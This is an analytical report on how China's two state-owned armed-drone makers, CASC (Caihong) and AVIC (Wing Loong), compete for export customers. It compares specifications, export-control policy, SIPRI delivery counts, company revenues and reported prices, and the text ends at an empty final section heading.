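# Caihong and Wing Loong: how China's two armed drone makers compete for export customers

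## The two makers and the drones they export

China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) and the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) are state-owned groups that sell armed drones abroad, often to the same governments. CASC makes the Caihong ("rainbow") series, usually shortened to CH. AVIC makes the Wing Loong series, also known in English as the Pterodactyl. The two series look alike and have similar uses, and outsiders have only partial evidence about which leads in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

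Most of the rivalry concerns armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones. These reusable aircraft can watch an area for many hours, fire missiles and fly home. One-way attack drones, by contrast, destroy themselves when they strike. They include loitering munitions, which search for a target first. CASC's drone company works on both types, so a figure for "Chinese drones sold" is hard to interpret without knowing which types it counts.

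### Who builds them and who sells them

The Caihong drones come from the China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics, a CASC subsidiary in Beijing. The academy controls Aerospace CH UAV, a company listed in Shenzhen that develops, builds and sells the aircraft. The company's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), lists production sites in Beijing, Tianjin and Zhejiang. The company also makes its own air-to-ground missiles, the AR series, in weight classes from 20 to 150 kg, so it can sell aircraft and ammunition together. It used to trade as Nanyang Technology, and plastic film still brings in more than two-fifths of its revenue, which makes total revenue a poor guide to its drone business.

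CASC's export agent is another subsidiary, Aerospace Long-March International Trade (ALIT). *Wings Along the BRI* (Alden, Fiala and colleagues, 2020), a study for the London School of Economics, links ALIT to the agreement for a CH-4 factory in Saudi Arabia. Aerospace CH UAV says it also reaches customers through tenders, agents and direct sales, and that it has long worked with China's arms-trading companies. The amount a foreign government pays ALIT for a package may differ from the amount Aerospace CH UAV records in its accounts.

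At AVIC, the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute designed the Wing Loong. AVIC UAS, a Shanghai-listed company that AVIC controls, makes it, and the trading company CATIC sells it abroad. Older accounts often credit the whole aircraft to the Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group, AVIC's manufacturing arm in the same city. CATIC's role also makes exports harder to count, because a sale to a trading company is not yet a delivery to a foreign air force. Reporting from the 2012 air show at Zhuhai in southern China, AIN (2012) put "sold" in quotation marks when it wrote that another aircraft maker, Hongdu, had sold 15 jet trainers to CATIC.

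The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a third state group with confusingly similar initials, also exports drones but makes neither of these two families.

Beijing could use its power to approve arms exports to divide customers between CASC and AVIC, or to stop one from undercutting the other, but it is unclear whether it does. Alden and colleagues note that exports need this approval and that the state may help its companies win contracts, though they find the exact links between company sales and foreign policy hard to pin down. The journalist Standaert, who reported from the same 2012 show, found other government offices promoting both groups and described AVIC as CASC's main competitor. Neither account identifies a body that coordinates the two groups' bids.

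### How the models compare

The CH-4 and the Wing Loong I are the closest match, and Standaert called them almost identical twins. In the class above, the CH-5 competes with the Wing Loong II. The figures below are as advertised. Alden and colleagues compiled most of the payload figures, and the CH-5's weight and endurance come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

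| Model | Maker | Take-off weight (advertised) | Payload (advertised) | Endurance (advertised) | Engine | First export order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-4 | CASC | about 1,300 kg | 345 kg | 30–40 hours | Piston | 2014 |
| Wing Loong I | AVIC | 1,100 kg | 200 kg | 20 hours | Piston | 2011 |
| CH-5 | CASC | 3,300 kg | 1,200 kg | up to 60 hours | Piston | None by May 2020; on order by 2024 |
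| Wing Loong II | AVIC | 4,200 kg | 400–480 kg | 32 hours | Turboprop | 2017 |

CASC's drones have the higher listed payload and endurance in both pairings, but there are reasons to doubt the comparison. A drone cannot carry its maximum payload for its maximum endurance, because weapons add drag and take up weight that could have gone to fuel. The CH-4's listed endurance of 30 hours is for reconnaissance and falls to about 12 on a strike mission. The CH-5's falls from 60 hours to about 30 when it carries eight missiles. "Payload" can also mean either weapons alone or weapons and sensors together, which may be why Asia Times (2016) gave the Wing Loong I only 220 pounds (100 kg), half the figure in the table. The two makers are probably counting different things, since the CH-5's advertised payload is more than a third of its take-off weight and the Wing Loong II's is about a tenth.

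The main difference in design is the engine in the larger aircraft. The smaller CH-4 and Wing Loong I both have piston engines of about 100 horsepower, which largely explains why they are so similar. CASC kept a piston engine in the larger CH-5, while AVIC gave the Wing Loong II a turboprop, a small gas turbine that drives a propeller. A piston engine burns less fuel than a turboprop, so the aircraft can stay up longer, but it produces less power and loses more of it as the air thins. The CH-5 has an advertised top speed of 120 knots (about 220 km/h) and a ceiling of 7,000 metres, compared with about 370 km/h and 9,900 metres for the Wing Loong II. CSIS judged that the CH-5's low ceiling left it more exposed to anti-aircraft weapons, which matters to buyers whose enemies have air defences.

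CSIS also notes that reaching 60 hours requires an optional heavy-fuel engine, which adds 20 to 30 percent to the standard endurance. The maker gives that version a range of 6,500 to 10,000 km, but CSIS thought the limits of China's command and control might keep it below 2,000 km in practice. The CH-5 has a practical appeal for existing customers because it shares a control system with the CH-4 and with the CH-3, a smaller and older armed model.

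The CH-9 is CASC's newer top-of-the-range drone and competes with AVIC's Wing Loong X. In a May 2025 interview with China Daily, an executive at CASC's academy presented the CH-9 as the high-end choice and said the academy had cheaper types for customers with less money. By August 2026, Aerospace CH UAV was reporting successful exports of the CH-9, without naming a buyer.

### Why a market opened for both

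The United States had armed drones long before China had any to sell, but it delayed or refused sales to most would-be buyers. It cited the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The regime now has 35 members, and its guidelines cover both armed and unarmed drones.

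According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the regime's strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers complete systems able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should treat any such export with "a strong presumption to deny" and approve it only on rare occasions. Category II covers less sensitive items and leaves governments more freedom. Washington has exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, so its refusals to other countries also depended on whom it trusted with them.

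China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It agreed in 1992 to adhere to the regime's guidelines, but that promise left its exporters considerable freedom. On their advertised payloads, the CH-4 and both Wing Loongs in the table fall below the 500 kg threshold, and only the CH-5 is clearly above it. Advertised payload is an imperfect test, however, because a drone that needs to fly only 300 km can carry less fuel and more payload. The Congressional Research Service notes that press and nongovernmental experts have named China as an exporter of Category I drones.

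Other suppliers did not fill the gap. Israel sold drones widely, but CSIS observes that political and strategic considerations limited its sales in the Middle East. *Winning streak*, Wong's report for the defence publisher Janes, describes China's customers as countries that could not get Western systems because of cost or politics. A change of policy in Washington should hurt CASC and AVIC if their customers bought Chinese drones mainly because of American refusals, but it should matter much less if the main reason was price.

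Washington has since changed its policy several times. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat selected Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption of denial for them. The Biden administration kept that policy and announced a more flexible reading of Category I in 2025. The largest change came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it does exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes an American official as saying the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China". The Jerusalem Post reported that the change cleared the way for a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, the large American armed drone that the CH-5 resembles.

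The Commerce Department, which licenses civilian and dual-use equipment and some military items, has also loosened its rules. According to the law firm Steptoe, a final rule in force since 13 August 2026 eases controls on certain drones, components and software. So by late 2026 the MTCR no longer obstructs American sales as it did when CASC and AVIC found their first customers, but approval is still discretionary. According to Air Force Times' *How Washington's drone policy is catching up to reality*, the reinterpretation came without clear principles on which drones the United States would export, or to whom.

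### How the rivals presented themselves

Foreign delegations can see much of what China has for sale at the biennial show in Zhuhai. In 2012 the two groups treated these visitors very differently. Standaert watched CASC's representatives talk freely about the CH-4 to a dozen officers from Myanmar, then to Kenyan officials who were planning a trip to Beijing. CASC had also built a floor-to-ceiling simulation of a drone attack, with technicians at screens in a mock war room. Guo Qian, a CASC director, admitted that the company's drones had not yet made much impact on the market and that competition was fierce.

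AVIC had a real Wing Loong on the tarmac, but guards kept foreign reporters and any other foreigners outside an official delegation away from the fence. Guides said they had no printed material on it. This did AVIC no obvious harm. By the count of Alden and colleagues, the Wing Loong I had won its first export order the year before, while the CH-4 did not get one until 2014. Public statements at an air show may have little to do with what a company tells a defence ministry in private.

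AVIC began to show its drones more openly. At the 2016 show it displayed the Wing Loong with several types of missile and guided bomb, Asia Times reported. In 2022 it brought the larger Wing Loong-10 in Chinese air force colours, which Majumdar and Parakala (2022), in *Airshow China 2022*, took as a sign that the aircraft had entered service. It helps a maker to show foreign customers that China's own forces use its drones, and CASC may be catching up with AVIC on this. An air force drone at the 2024 show looked much like CASC's CH-9, and Kadidal, in *PLA Air Force showcases new reconnaissance-strike UCAV*, suggested that it could replace older Wing Loongs in Chinese service.

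Both groups have again sought export buyers in 2026. In September, AVIC took the Wing Loong-10B and various missiles to the El Alamein air show in Egypt, according to Liang (2026) in *Wing Loong-10B with diverse missiles at Egypt airshow*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CASC's academy has promised to show the full-scale, operational CH-9 and stealthy CH-7 at the Zhuhai show from 7 to 13 December, Zhao (2026) reported in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*. Deng (2026) adds in *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* that the CH-9 will appear in three mission configurations, alongside two new low-cost drones CASC has designed for mass production.

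Displaying a drone at an air show does not mean it is ready for export. In FlightGlobal's *Unmanned air vehicle models are a major attraction at Zhuhai*, an article from the early 2010s, the analyst Douglas Barrie called the show a "modellers' paradise" and questioned how closely its models matched the programmes China's military was funding. The same caution applies to the CH-7 now. Trevithick (2026), in *China’s Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow*, could not confirm that the aircraft on display is a flyable prototype, and treats its sale abroad as only a possibility.

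## What independent counts of deliveries show

AVIC leads CASC on the most complete measure of deliveries available to outsiders. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) scores every major weapon for its military value, and AVIC's Wing Loong II alone accounted for about 65 percent of the points for China's drone exports between 2016 and 2025. The figures behind that share come from *无人产品谱系日臻完善，内外需求驱动价值回升* (王, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Chinese stockbroker Changjiang Securities. It is less clear which group has delivered more aircraft, and the published totals for the boom years before 2019 do not separate Caihong drones from Wing Loongs.

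Most delivery figures come from SIPRI's database, even when a think tank, a newspaper or a broker publishes them. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share SIPRI's gaps.

### How SIPRI counts

SIPRI's *Sources and methods* explains that the institute's researchers work only from published material, such as defence magazines, newspapers, company reports, parliamentary records, blogs and the United Nations' arms register. They record a deal once they have reliable information that a buyer has placed an order or deliveries have begun. For each deal they list the model, the numbers ordered and delivered, and the years, with brackets around anything uncertain. Sources often disagree about numbers, and sometimes about the type of weapon, so many entries are cautious estimates.

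SIPRI's register lists both orders and deliveries, but its statistics on the volume of trade cover only deliveries. People who quote SIPRI do not always make clear which they have used.

SIPRI's database includes reusable drones with a loaded weight of at least 150 kg, and the CH-4 and both Wing Loongs are well above that minimum. SIPRI classes one-way attack drones as missiles. An older version of SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, with examples from 2021, set the minimum at 20 kg, so early totals for Chinese drones may include small reconnaissance aircraft that would not qualify now. SIPRI also replaces the whole dataset every year, so a total published in 2019 may differ from the current figure for the same period.

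SIPRI counts arms that a buyer builds under licence as deliveries from the licensing country, but it credits jointly produced arms to the country where final assembly takes place. A Caihong or Wing Loong assembled in a customer's factory could fall under either rule, depending on how SIPRI classifies the project.

To compare different kinds of weapons, SIPRI multiplies the number delivered by a score for each type, the trend-indicator value (TIV). It bases the scores on a core set of weapons with known production costs, and scores other weapons by comparing them with this set on weight, speed, range, payload, electronics, engine and year of production. A new F-15 Advanced Eagle fighter scores 75 million, so the six that the United States delivered to Qatar in 2025 count as 450 million. A used weapon normally scores 40 percent of a new one. Drones score low. Ten years of Wing Loong II exports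 total 576 million, less than the score for eight of those F-15s.

The TIV does not measure price, and SIPRI warns against comparing it with sales values. It also excludes much of what a drone customer pays for, because SIPRI leaves support equipment and repair services out of the database and counts guided missiles separately. SIPRI probably lacks production costs for the Chinese drones, in which case their scores depend on the makers' inconsistent published specifications.

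### The boom before 2019

Defense Mirror's *China Moves to Number One Spot in Combat Drone Export* (2019) reported SIPRI's count of 153 Chinese armed drones exported to 13 countries in 2014–18. That was an increase of about 1,430 percent from only about ten aircraft in the previous five years. According to South China Morning Post's *China sells arms to more countries*, China was then the world's leading exporter of armed drones, although its total arms exports had grown by just 2.7 percent.

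CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, also drawn from SIPRI, counts 181 Chinese drones of all kinds delivered to 13 countries in 2008–18, including 163 that could carry out strikes. Subtracting the 153 armed drones delivered in 2014–18 leaves ten for 2008–13, the same number that the growth rate implies. The 163 are part of the 181, but a later paper from the Indian defence institute IDSA, *China's Increasing Global Drone Footprint*, lists "181 fighter/combat drones and 163 strike-capable UAVs", which a reader could easily add up to 344.

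CSIS also gives each main buyer's share of the 181, which converts neatly into aircraft:

| Buyer, 2008–18 | Share of Chinese drone exports | Implied number of aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22.1% | 40 |
| Saudi Arabia | 19.3% | 35 |
| Egypt | 15.5% | 28 |
| Pakistan | 13.8% | 25 |

The three Middle Eastern buyers took 103 of the 181 drones delivered, or 57 percent. With so few large customers, one or two big contracts could put either Chinese maker ahead.

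### How the total divides between Caihong and Wing Loong

SIPRI's register names the model in each deal, so anyone can in principle work out a split, but for the boom years the published summaries give only the national total. In *The Sky's the Limit*, a study for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Madhavan writes that the Emirates bought the Wing Loong and then the Wing Loong II, and that Saudi Arabia's largest Chinese drone order, in 2017, was for the Wing Loong II. These purchases suggest that AVIC had the larger share. They aren't enough to calculate that share, because a country can operate both families and part of a 2017 order may have arrived after 2018.

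The evidence for 2016–25 is better. Using SIPRI data, 王 and colleagues put China's drone exports at 880 million TIV, including 576 million for the Wing Loong II. By this measure it was the world's third most exported drone model, behind Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 and the American MQ-9. The other 304 million covers the Wing Loong I, two versions of the CH-4, the CH-5, and the WJ-700 from CASIC, the third state group. 王 and colleagues give no separate totals for these models.

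Even if CASC accounted for all of the remaining 304 million points, AVIC would still lead by 576 million to 304 million, or nearly two to one. AVIC's lead must be larger than that, because some of the remainder belongs to the Wing Loong I and the WJ-700. The broker has an interest here, because its report recommends buying shares in AVIC UAS, the company that makes the Wing Loong. But the underlying data come from SIPRI and are free to check, and a modest error would not reverse so wide a gap.

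AVIC could be far ahead in TIV but only slightly ahead, or even behind, in the number of aircraft delivered, because the heavier Wing Loong II has a higher TIV per aircraft than the CH-4. Its advertised take-off weight is about three times that of the CH-4. If its TIV were also three times as high, and all of the 304 million came from CH-4s, CASC would have delivered almost 1.6 times as many CH-4s as AVIC delivered Wing Loong IIs. This is an extreme case, and it leaves out the Wing Loong I.

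Using SIPRI's aircraft counts up to 2024, Madhavan finds that the Wing Loong I and II make up most of China's armed-drone exports, though she gives no percentage. AVIC therefore probably leads in number of aircraft too, by an unknown margin. Because both studies use SIPRI's data, any large Caihong sale missing from that data would be missing from both.

Neither study breaks down the two families' deliveries by region. A worldwide lead for AVIC does not prove that it leads in Africa or Asia, especially when so many of the early exports went to the Middle East.

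### Why China's share can be 0.4 percent or 28.5 percent

Recent estimates of China's share of the world drone market differ mainly because they cover different kinds of drones and use different units. SIPRI data charted by the publisher Visual Capitalist show that China supplied 64 of the 16,822 drones exported in 2022–25, or 0.4 percent. 王 and colleagues put China's share at 28.52 percent for 2015–24.

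About 97 percent of the 16,822 drones were one-way attack drones, which leaves roughly 505 reusable aircraft. If all 64 Chinese drones were reusable, China's share of that group was about 13 percent. Because the 97 percent figure is rounded, the share could be as low as 11 percent (if 96.5 percent were one-way, leaving 589 reusable aircraft) or as high as 15 percent (if 97.5 percent were, leaving 421). It would be lower if any of the 64 were one-way drones.

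An average Chinese export probably has a higher TIV than an average Turkish one, because a Wing Loong II weighs up to 4,200 kg at take-off and a Bayraktar TB2 only 700 kg. If China supplied 13 of every 100 reusable drones and each had twice the TIV of a drone from elsewhere, China's share of the total would be 23 percent (26 of 113 points). For that share to reach 28.5 percent, each Chinese drone would need about 2.7 times the TIV of the others.

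The two figures probably do not need to match, because they also cover different periods. The ten years from 2015 to 2024 include most of China's boom, while the count of 64 begins in 2022, so the periods overlap by only three years. The 0.4 percent mainly reflects the huge trade in cheap one-way drones, and the 28.5 percent owes much to deliveries made before Turkey caught up. Neither is a good estimate of China's current share of the market for armed MALE drones. The 13 percent is closer, although it includes unarmed reusable drones.

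The broker's own ranking also changed from one year to the next. For 2015–24 it places China second, with 935 million TIV against 1,014 million for the United States. For 2016–25 it places China third, with 880 million, behind the United States on 1,166 million and Turkey on 1,164 million. China's 880 million is about 23 percent of the total for all exporters in the later ranking, down from 28.5 percent a year earlier.

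Moving the window by one year may not explain all of this. Turkey's total rose from below China's 935 million TIV to 1,164 million, a gain of at least 229 million, while drone deliveries from all countries in 2024 came to 372 million. SIPRI's annual revision may have contributed, and the broker may have widened its selection. The broker's later chart includes two one-way attack drones, Iran's Shahed-136 and the American Phoenix Ghost, and ranks Iran fourth. Its chart of the main exporters for 2015–24 omits Iran. Without Iran, China's share for 2016–25 would be about 25 percent.

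The broker also describes its TIV figures as orders, although SIPRI bases them on deliveries. It then converts them into money at $4.11 per TIV to estimate the size of the market in yuan, but SIPRI advises against this kind of use. The comparison between models still holds despite these mistakes, but the market estimate deserves little weight.

SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 percent of China's arms exports in 2021–25 went to Asia and Oceania, including 61 percent to Pakistan, and 13 percent went to Africa. Serbia received 6.8 percent, which leaves about 3 percent for the Middle East, the Americas and the rest of Europe. These percentages cover ships, aircraft and missiles as well as drones, so they don't measure either drone maker's regional share. But the small share left for the Middle East suggests that most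 of the Chinese drones in the region's fleets were delivered before 2021.

### Other counts and why they disagree

The main alternative to SIPRI is a dataset from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2024) tracks transfers of military-grade drones between 1995 and 1 September 2023. It includes drones of every size and capability, according to the CNAS summary reproduced in UAS Vision's *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation*. CNAS finds that Chinese sales peaked in 2014 and that Turkey had become the largest supplier by 2021. A 2014 peak is compatible with SIPRI's high totals for 2014–18, since aircraft can arrive years after a sale.

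The most quoted CNAS figures count sales, so a sale of three aircraft counts as much as a sale of fifty. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye leads as top drone supplier* reports that Turkey, China and the United States had made 69 armed-drone sales to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, which gives Turkey about 45 sales and China about 18. These are shares of the three countries' combined sales, which exclude sales by Israel and Iran. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) gives 65 percent as Turkey's share of the global military drone market. If this is the same figure, it overstates Turkey's position.

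Counts based on SIPRI also vary, mainly because some use orders rather than deliveries. Madhavan lists 18 buyers and roughly how many aircraft each has ordered. The orders add up to 415, but her text puts China's exports at over 200. Her figure of 103 for Pakistan may well include 48 Wing Loong IIs that the two countries planned to build together, according to a 2018 statement by the Pakistani air force. She found no later details of that project. In 2026 the Takshashila Institution published a new tally from SIPRI data, with about 68 combat drones for Pakistan and roughly 300 or more for all buyers in 2015–25. Both lists give Saudi Arabia about 85, but the figure for the Emirates is 50 in Madhavan's list and about 30 in the new one.

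| Count | Period | What it counts | Result for China | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2008–18 | All drones delivered | 181 | 13 |
| Defense Mirror | 2014–18 | Armed drones exported | 153 | 13 |
| IDSA | 2013–23 | Combat drones delivered | More than 200 | 17 |
| Madhavan | To 2024 | Armed drones ordered | 415 | 18, one without a number |
| Takshashila Institution | 2015–25 | Combat drones sold | 300 or more | At least 16 |
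| 王 and colleagues | 2016–25 | TIV | 880 million | Not given |
| Hürriyet Daily News, from CNAS | Since 2018 | Armed-drone sales | About 18 of 69 | Not given for China alone |

Counts that use wider definitions are much larger. *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a dataset by the magazine Military Africa that records 1,959 drones bought by 34 African countries since 1980. That is several times any of the counts above of China's armed-drone exports worldwide, but it includes more than 150 types from 21 supplier countries, so it can't be used as the total for calculating Caihong's or Wing Loong's share of sales.

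Secrecy is harder to correct for than definitions. George and colleagues warn that Algeria, which is fifth on Madhavan's list with 29 aircraft, often conceals its arms imports, and that transfers to African wars are difficult to track. Madhavan gives only a question mark for Ethiopia, despite many reports that it has used both the Wing Loong II and the CH-4. Counting deliveries to Ethiopia would raise both makers' totals, but nobody outside the deals can tell which would rise more.

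## What the makers' accounts and reported prices show

AVIC UAS, the AVIC company that makes the Wing Loong, now has the larger drone business, but its lead in exports is much smaller than its total revenue suggests. Its revenue was 3.02 billion yuan in 2025, nearly two-thirds of it from customers in China, which leaves a little over 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) from exports. Aerospace CH UAV, its CASC rival, reported 376 million yuan of overseas revenue in the first half of 2026. Reported prices are even less useful for comparing the two makers, because the figures for the two drone families cover different things.

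### How both makers claim to lead

The fullest account of Caihong sales comes from Wang Zhaokui, an executive at the CASC academy that controls Aerospace CH UAV. In *Chinese drones hailed in global market as 'sharp' weapon against terrorism* (Zhao, 2025), Wang said the academy had sold more than 200 medium-sized and large combat drones to over ten countries and earned China about $2 billion. The first delivery was in 2003. More than 100 of the drones were CH-4s, which he said made the model China's best-selling combat drone abroad.

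AVIC UAS made a different claim in June 2022, shortly before it listed in Shanghai. In an article based on an interview with its general manager, Li Yongguang, the China Securities Journal (2022) reported that the Wing Loong ranked second in the world market for strike drones. The article did not specify whether the ranking was based on aircraft, orders or money.

In 中信建投证券、中航证券's *关于中航（成都）无人机系统股份有限公司2025 年持续督导年度报告书*, a later supervisory report on the company, the brokers that sponsored the listing go further and call the Wing Loong China's best-selling family of medium and large drones, counting sales at home and abroad. One of the two brokers, 中航证券, belongs to AVIC. The other, 中信建投证券, also sponsored a share issue by Aerospace CH UAV, and in that role helped prepare a 2021 reply to the securities regulator in which Aerospace CH UAV called itself China's largest drone exporter by volume.

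These claims can all be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AVIC had exported 90 Wing Loong Is and 90 Wing Loong IIs and sold another 100 in China, while CASC had exported 200 Caihongs, including 100 CH-4s, and sold 50 in China. The CH-4 would be the best-selling model abroad and CASC the larger exporter, but the Wing Loong would be the larger family overall, by 280 to 250. The makers' figures for flying time also count different things. Wang said the Caihong had flown nearly 70,000 hours in combat operations by 2025, while Li said the Wing Loong had flown more than 100,000 hours of all kinds by 2022.

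Aerospace CH UAV has also softened its wording. In its 2026 half-year report, the company claims only a "leading share" of China's military drone exports and describes itself as one of the Chinese companies that export to the most countries. The change could reflect AVIC's growth or just more careful drafting.

Wang's total of 200 is hard to reconcile with independent counts. If 200 of the roughly 300 drones in the Takshashila Institution's tally for 2015–25 were Caihongs, only about 100 could be Wing Loongs or other models, yet Madhavan found that most were Wing Loongs. Wang's count starts much earlier, and he spoke of drones "sold", which may include some that CASC had yet to deliver. SIPRI may also have missed some Caihong deliveries.

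His $2 billion figure is easier to believe. In 2018–20, Aerospace CH UAV sold other CASC companies 3.5 billion yuan (about $500 million) worth of products and services, nearly all of them drones, missiles and related services. Some of these may have been for Chinese customers.

### Which company sells more

AVIC UAS publishes its accounts under its Chinese short name, 中无人机. According to its *2024 年年度报告* (中无人机, 2025), revenue was 2.77 billion yuan in 2022 and 2.66 billion in 2023, then fell by 74 percent to 0.69 billion in 2024. The company blamed changes in demand, a shift in the pace of Chinese purchases and delays by major customers. Revenue rebounded to 3.02 billion yuan in 2025 (中无人机, 2026). Because revenue varies this much, the choice of year can determine which maker looks bigger.

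The table compares AVIC UAS's revenue with Aerospace CH UAV's drone revenue, which excludes its plastic film sales. The 2019 and 2020 figures for Aerospace CH UAV are minimums because they include only sales to its largest drone customers.

| Period | AVIC UAS (million yuan) | Aerospace CH UAV, drones only (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 251 | At least 1,397 |
| 2020 | 1,217 | At least 1,266 |
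| First half of 2025 | 439 | 427 |
| Full year 2025 | 3,016 | Less than AVIC UAS |
| First half of 2026 | At least 574 (first quarter alone) | 482 |

The full-year ranking for 2025 and AVIC UAS's first-quarter figure for 2026 come from the broker's report by 王 and colleagues.

CASC's company was far ahead of AVIC UAS in 2019, but the two were close in 2020. The 2019 gap may partly reflect reorganisation at AVIC. AVIC UAS acquired some of its core Wing Loong technology by transfer, so other AVIC companies may have booked some of the earlier sales.

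Half-year figures are a poor guide to annual revenue. The two companies were almost level in the first half of 2025, but AVIC UAS earned 85 percent of its revenue for the year in the second half. It was still clearly ahead in the first half of 2026, because it earned more in the first quarter alone than Aerospace CH UAV earned from drones in all six months.

AVIC's lead in complete packages may be larger than the table shows. Aerospace CH UAV counts its missiles in its drone business, while AVIC UAS describes its product as aircraft, ground stations, mission equipment and support. The money a Wing Loong customer spends on missiles therefore probably goes to another company.

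### How much of it is exports

AVIC UAS's accounts for 2024 show no foreign revenue because the company has to export through a licensed trading company, and it books sales to traders in China as domestic. CATIC, AVIC's trading arm, bought 578 million yuan of AVIC UAS's products that year, or 84 percent of the total. Most of these were presumably for foreign customers.

王 and colleagues report that domestic sales made up nearly two-thirds of AVIC UAS's revenue in 2025, overtaking exports for the first time. The company's own figures are consistent with this. It sold 1.07 billion yuan of goods and services to companies in the AVIC group, or 35.5 percent of its revenue, which would roughly match the export share if nearly all of those sales went to CATIC for export.

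On these figures, AVIC UAS's exports nearly doubled in 2025 but did not set a record. If exports had never before made up less than half of revenue, they were worth at least 1.39 billion yuan in 2022 and 1.33 billion in 2023. The company expects its sales to the AVIC group to total 1.35 billion yuan in 2026. In 2025 those sales fell almost a quarter short of its 1.4 billion yuan forecast.

By the same reasoning, AVIC UAS earned between 6 and 11 billion yuan (roughly $0.9–1.6 billion) from exports over the seven years 2019–25. Wang's $2 billion for the Caihong is higher but covers more than 20 years. That figure may also be the full amount that foreign governments paid, while AVIC UAS records only what CATIC paid the factory.

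Aerospace CH UAV reported foreign revenue of 376 million yuan for the first half of 2026, but this could overstate or understate its drone exports. The figure covers the whole company, which also supplies film to Samsung and LG, so some of the revenue may come from film. Aerospace CH UAV also told the regulator in 2021 that it had no arms export licence and relied on trading companies. If it books some of those sales as domestic, as AVIC UAS does, the figure leaves out drones that went abroad. Doubling it gives about 750 million yuan a year, less than AVIC UAS's exports in 2025, but AVIC UAS's results show that doubling a half-year figure can be unreliable.

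Exports matter more to profits than to sales. Aerospace CH UAV's gross margin on overseas revenue was 39 percent, meaning that 39 percent of that revenue was left after the direct cost of what it sold. Overseas gross profit was 147 million yuan, out of 170 million for the whole company. The film business contributed only 6 million at home and abroad combined, so most of the overseas profit must have come from drones. AVIC UAS's gross margin fell from 32 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025, which 王 and colleagues attribute to the larger share of domestic sales.

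Neither company has collected all the money it reports as revenue. Customers owed Aerospace CH UAV 3.85 billion yuan in June 2026, more than four times its revenue for the half-year. AVIC UAS's customers owed it 2.75 billion yuan at the end of 2025, up from 0.46 billion a year earlier. Its operations used 1.39 billion yuan in cash during its best year for sales.

The accounts don't show how many aircraft either company sold. AVIC UAS leaves its unit sales blank, citing secrecy rules, and identifies some customers only by a letter. If an average Wing Loong brought in $4 million, the company's 2025 revenue would equal sales of about 108 aircraft. At $10 million, it would equal 43. The company says it can build 200 a year, so either number is possible.

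### What a drone costs

Press reports have put the Wing Loong I at about $1 million, the Wing Loong II at $1–2 million, the CH-4 at about $4 million and the CH-5 at less than half the price of an American MQ-9. These figures are rough, and the reports seldom list what the price includes. The US Air Force has priced four MQ-9s, with sensors, a ground station and a satellite link, at $56.5 million in 2011 dollars, or about $14 million per aircraft.

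Sales totals suggest that a working Chinese system costs customers much more than the prices reported in the press. Wang's total of $2 billion for just over 200 drones works out to a little under $10 million each. That probably includes missiles, ground stations, training and support, and perhaps the two assembly lines that the academy has delivered abroad. The average also covers small and large models over two decades, so it is not the price of a CH-4 or any other model.

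The lowest reported package price for the Wing Loong II is for Pakistan's planned order of 48 aircraft. Reports valued the order at $100–200 million, or $2.1–4.2 million per aircraft. At that price, the Wing Loong II appears to cost less than half the Caihong average, even though it is much heavier than the CH-4.

The comparison is unsound because the Pakistani figure probably covers much less. Pakistan was to help build the aircraft, so it may have expected to pay for part of the work separately. If the figure also left out missiles and ground stations, that could explain much of the difference. It is also a press estimate for a project with no confirmed deliveries, whereas Wang was describing two decades of sales.

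To forecast Chinese demand, 王 and colleagues assume that a medium-sized military drone costs 100 million yuan (about $14 million), more than three times the top of the Pakistani range. They appear to put the Wing Loong II in this class, since they count 234 medium-sized drones in Chinese service and no large ones. They give no source for the price, so it is weak evidence of what the air force pays and even weaker evidence of what a foreign customer would pay.

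The makers' price claims compare their drones with Western ones. Wang said that a Middle Eastern army aviation commander had told him the CH-4 was over 30 percent cheaper than Western drones of the same type. This figure is a customer's remark retold by the seller, but it is surprisingly low. At $1–4 million, a CH-4 would be far more than 30 percent cheaper than an MQ-9, although the MQ-9 is a much larger aircraft. The commander may have been comparing complete systems, where a cheaper aircraft reduces the total price by a smaller percentage.

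### The reported Saudi order for 300

Saudi Arabia reportedly ordered 300 Wing Loong IIs, but recorded deliveries are far lower. Madhavan and the Takshashila Institution list roughly 85 Chinese drones for the kingdom, which would be only 28 percent of the reported order even if all were Wing Loong IIs. The reported order is also about as large as the Takshashila Institution's total for all of China's customers.

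AVIC UAS's revenue also casts doubt on the order for 300 aircraft. At $10 million each, they would cost $3 billion, but the company's entire revenue for 2019–25, including sales in China, was about $1.9 billion. At the Pakistani price of $2.1–4.2 million, the order would cost $0.6–1.3 billion, which would be possible only if Saudi Arabia accounted for a very large share of the company's export income. Unrecorded deliveries could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely that more than 200 large aircraft went unrecorded.

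The number may have come from a long-term plan, an option to buy more or a target for local production. Wherever it came from, it should not count towards AVIC's sales.

### Whether one maker undercuts the other

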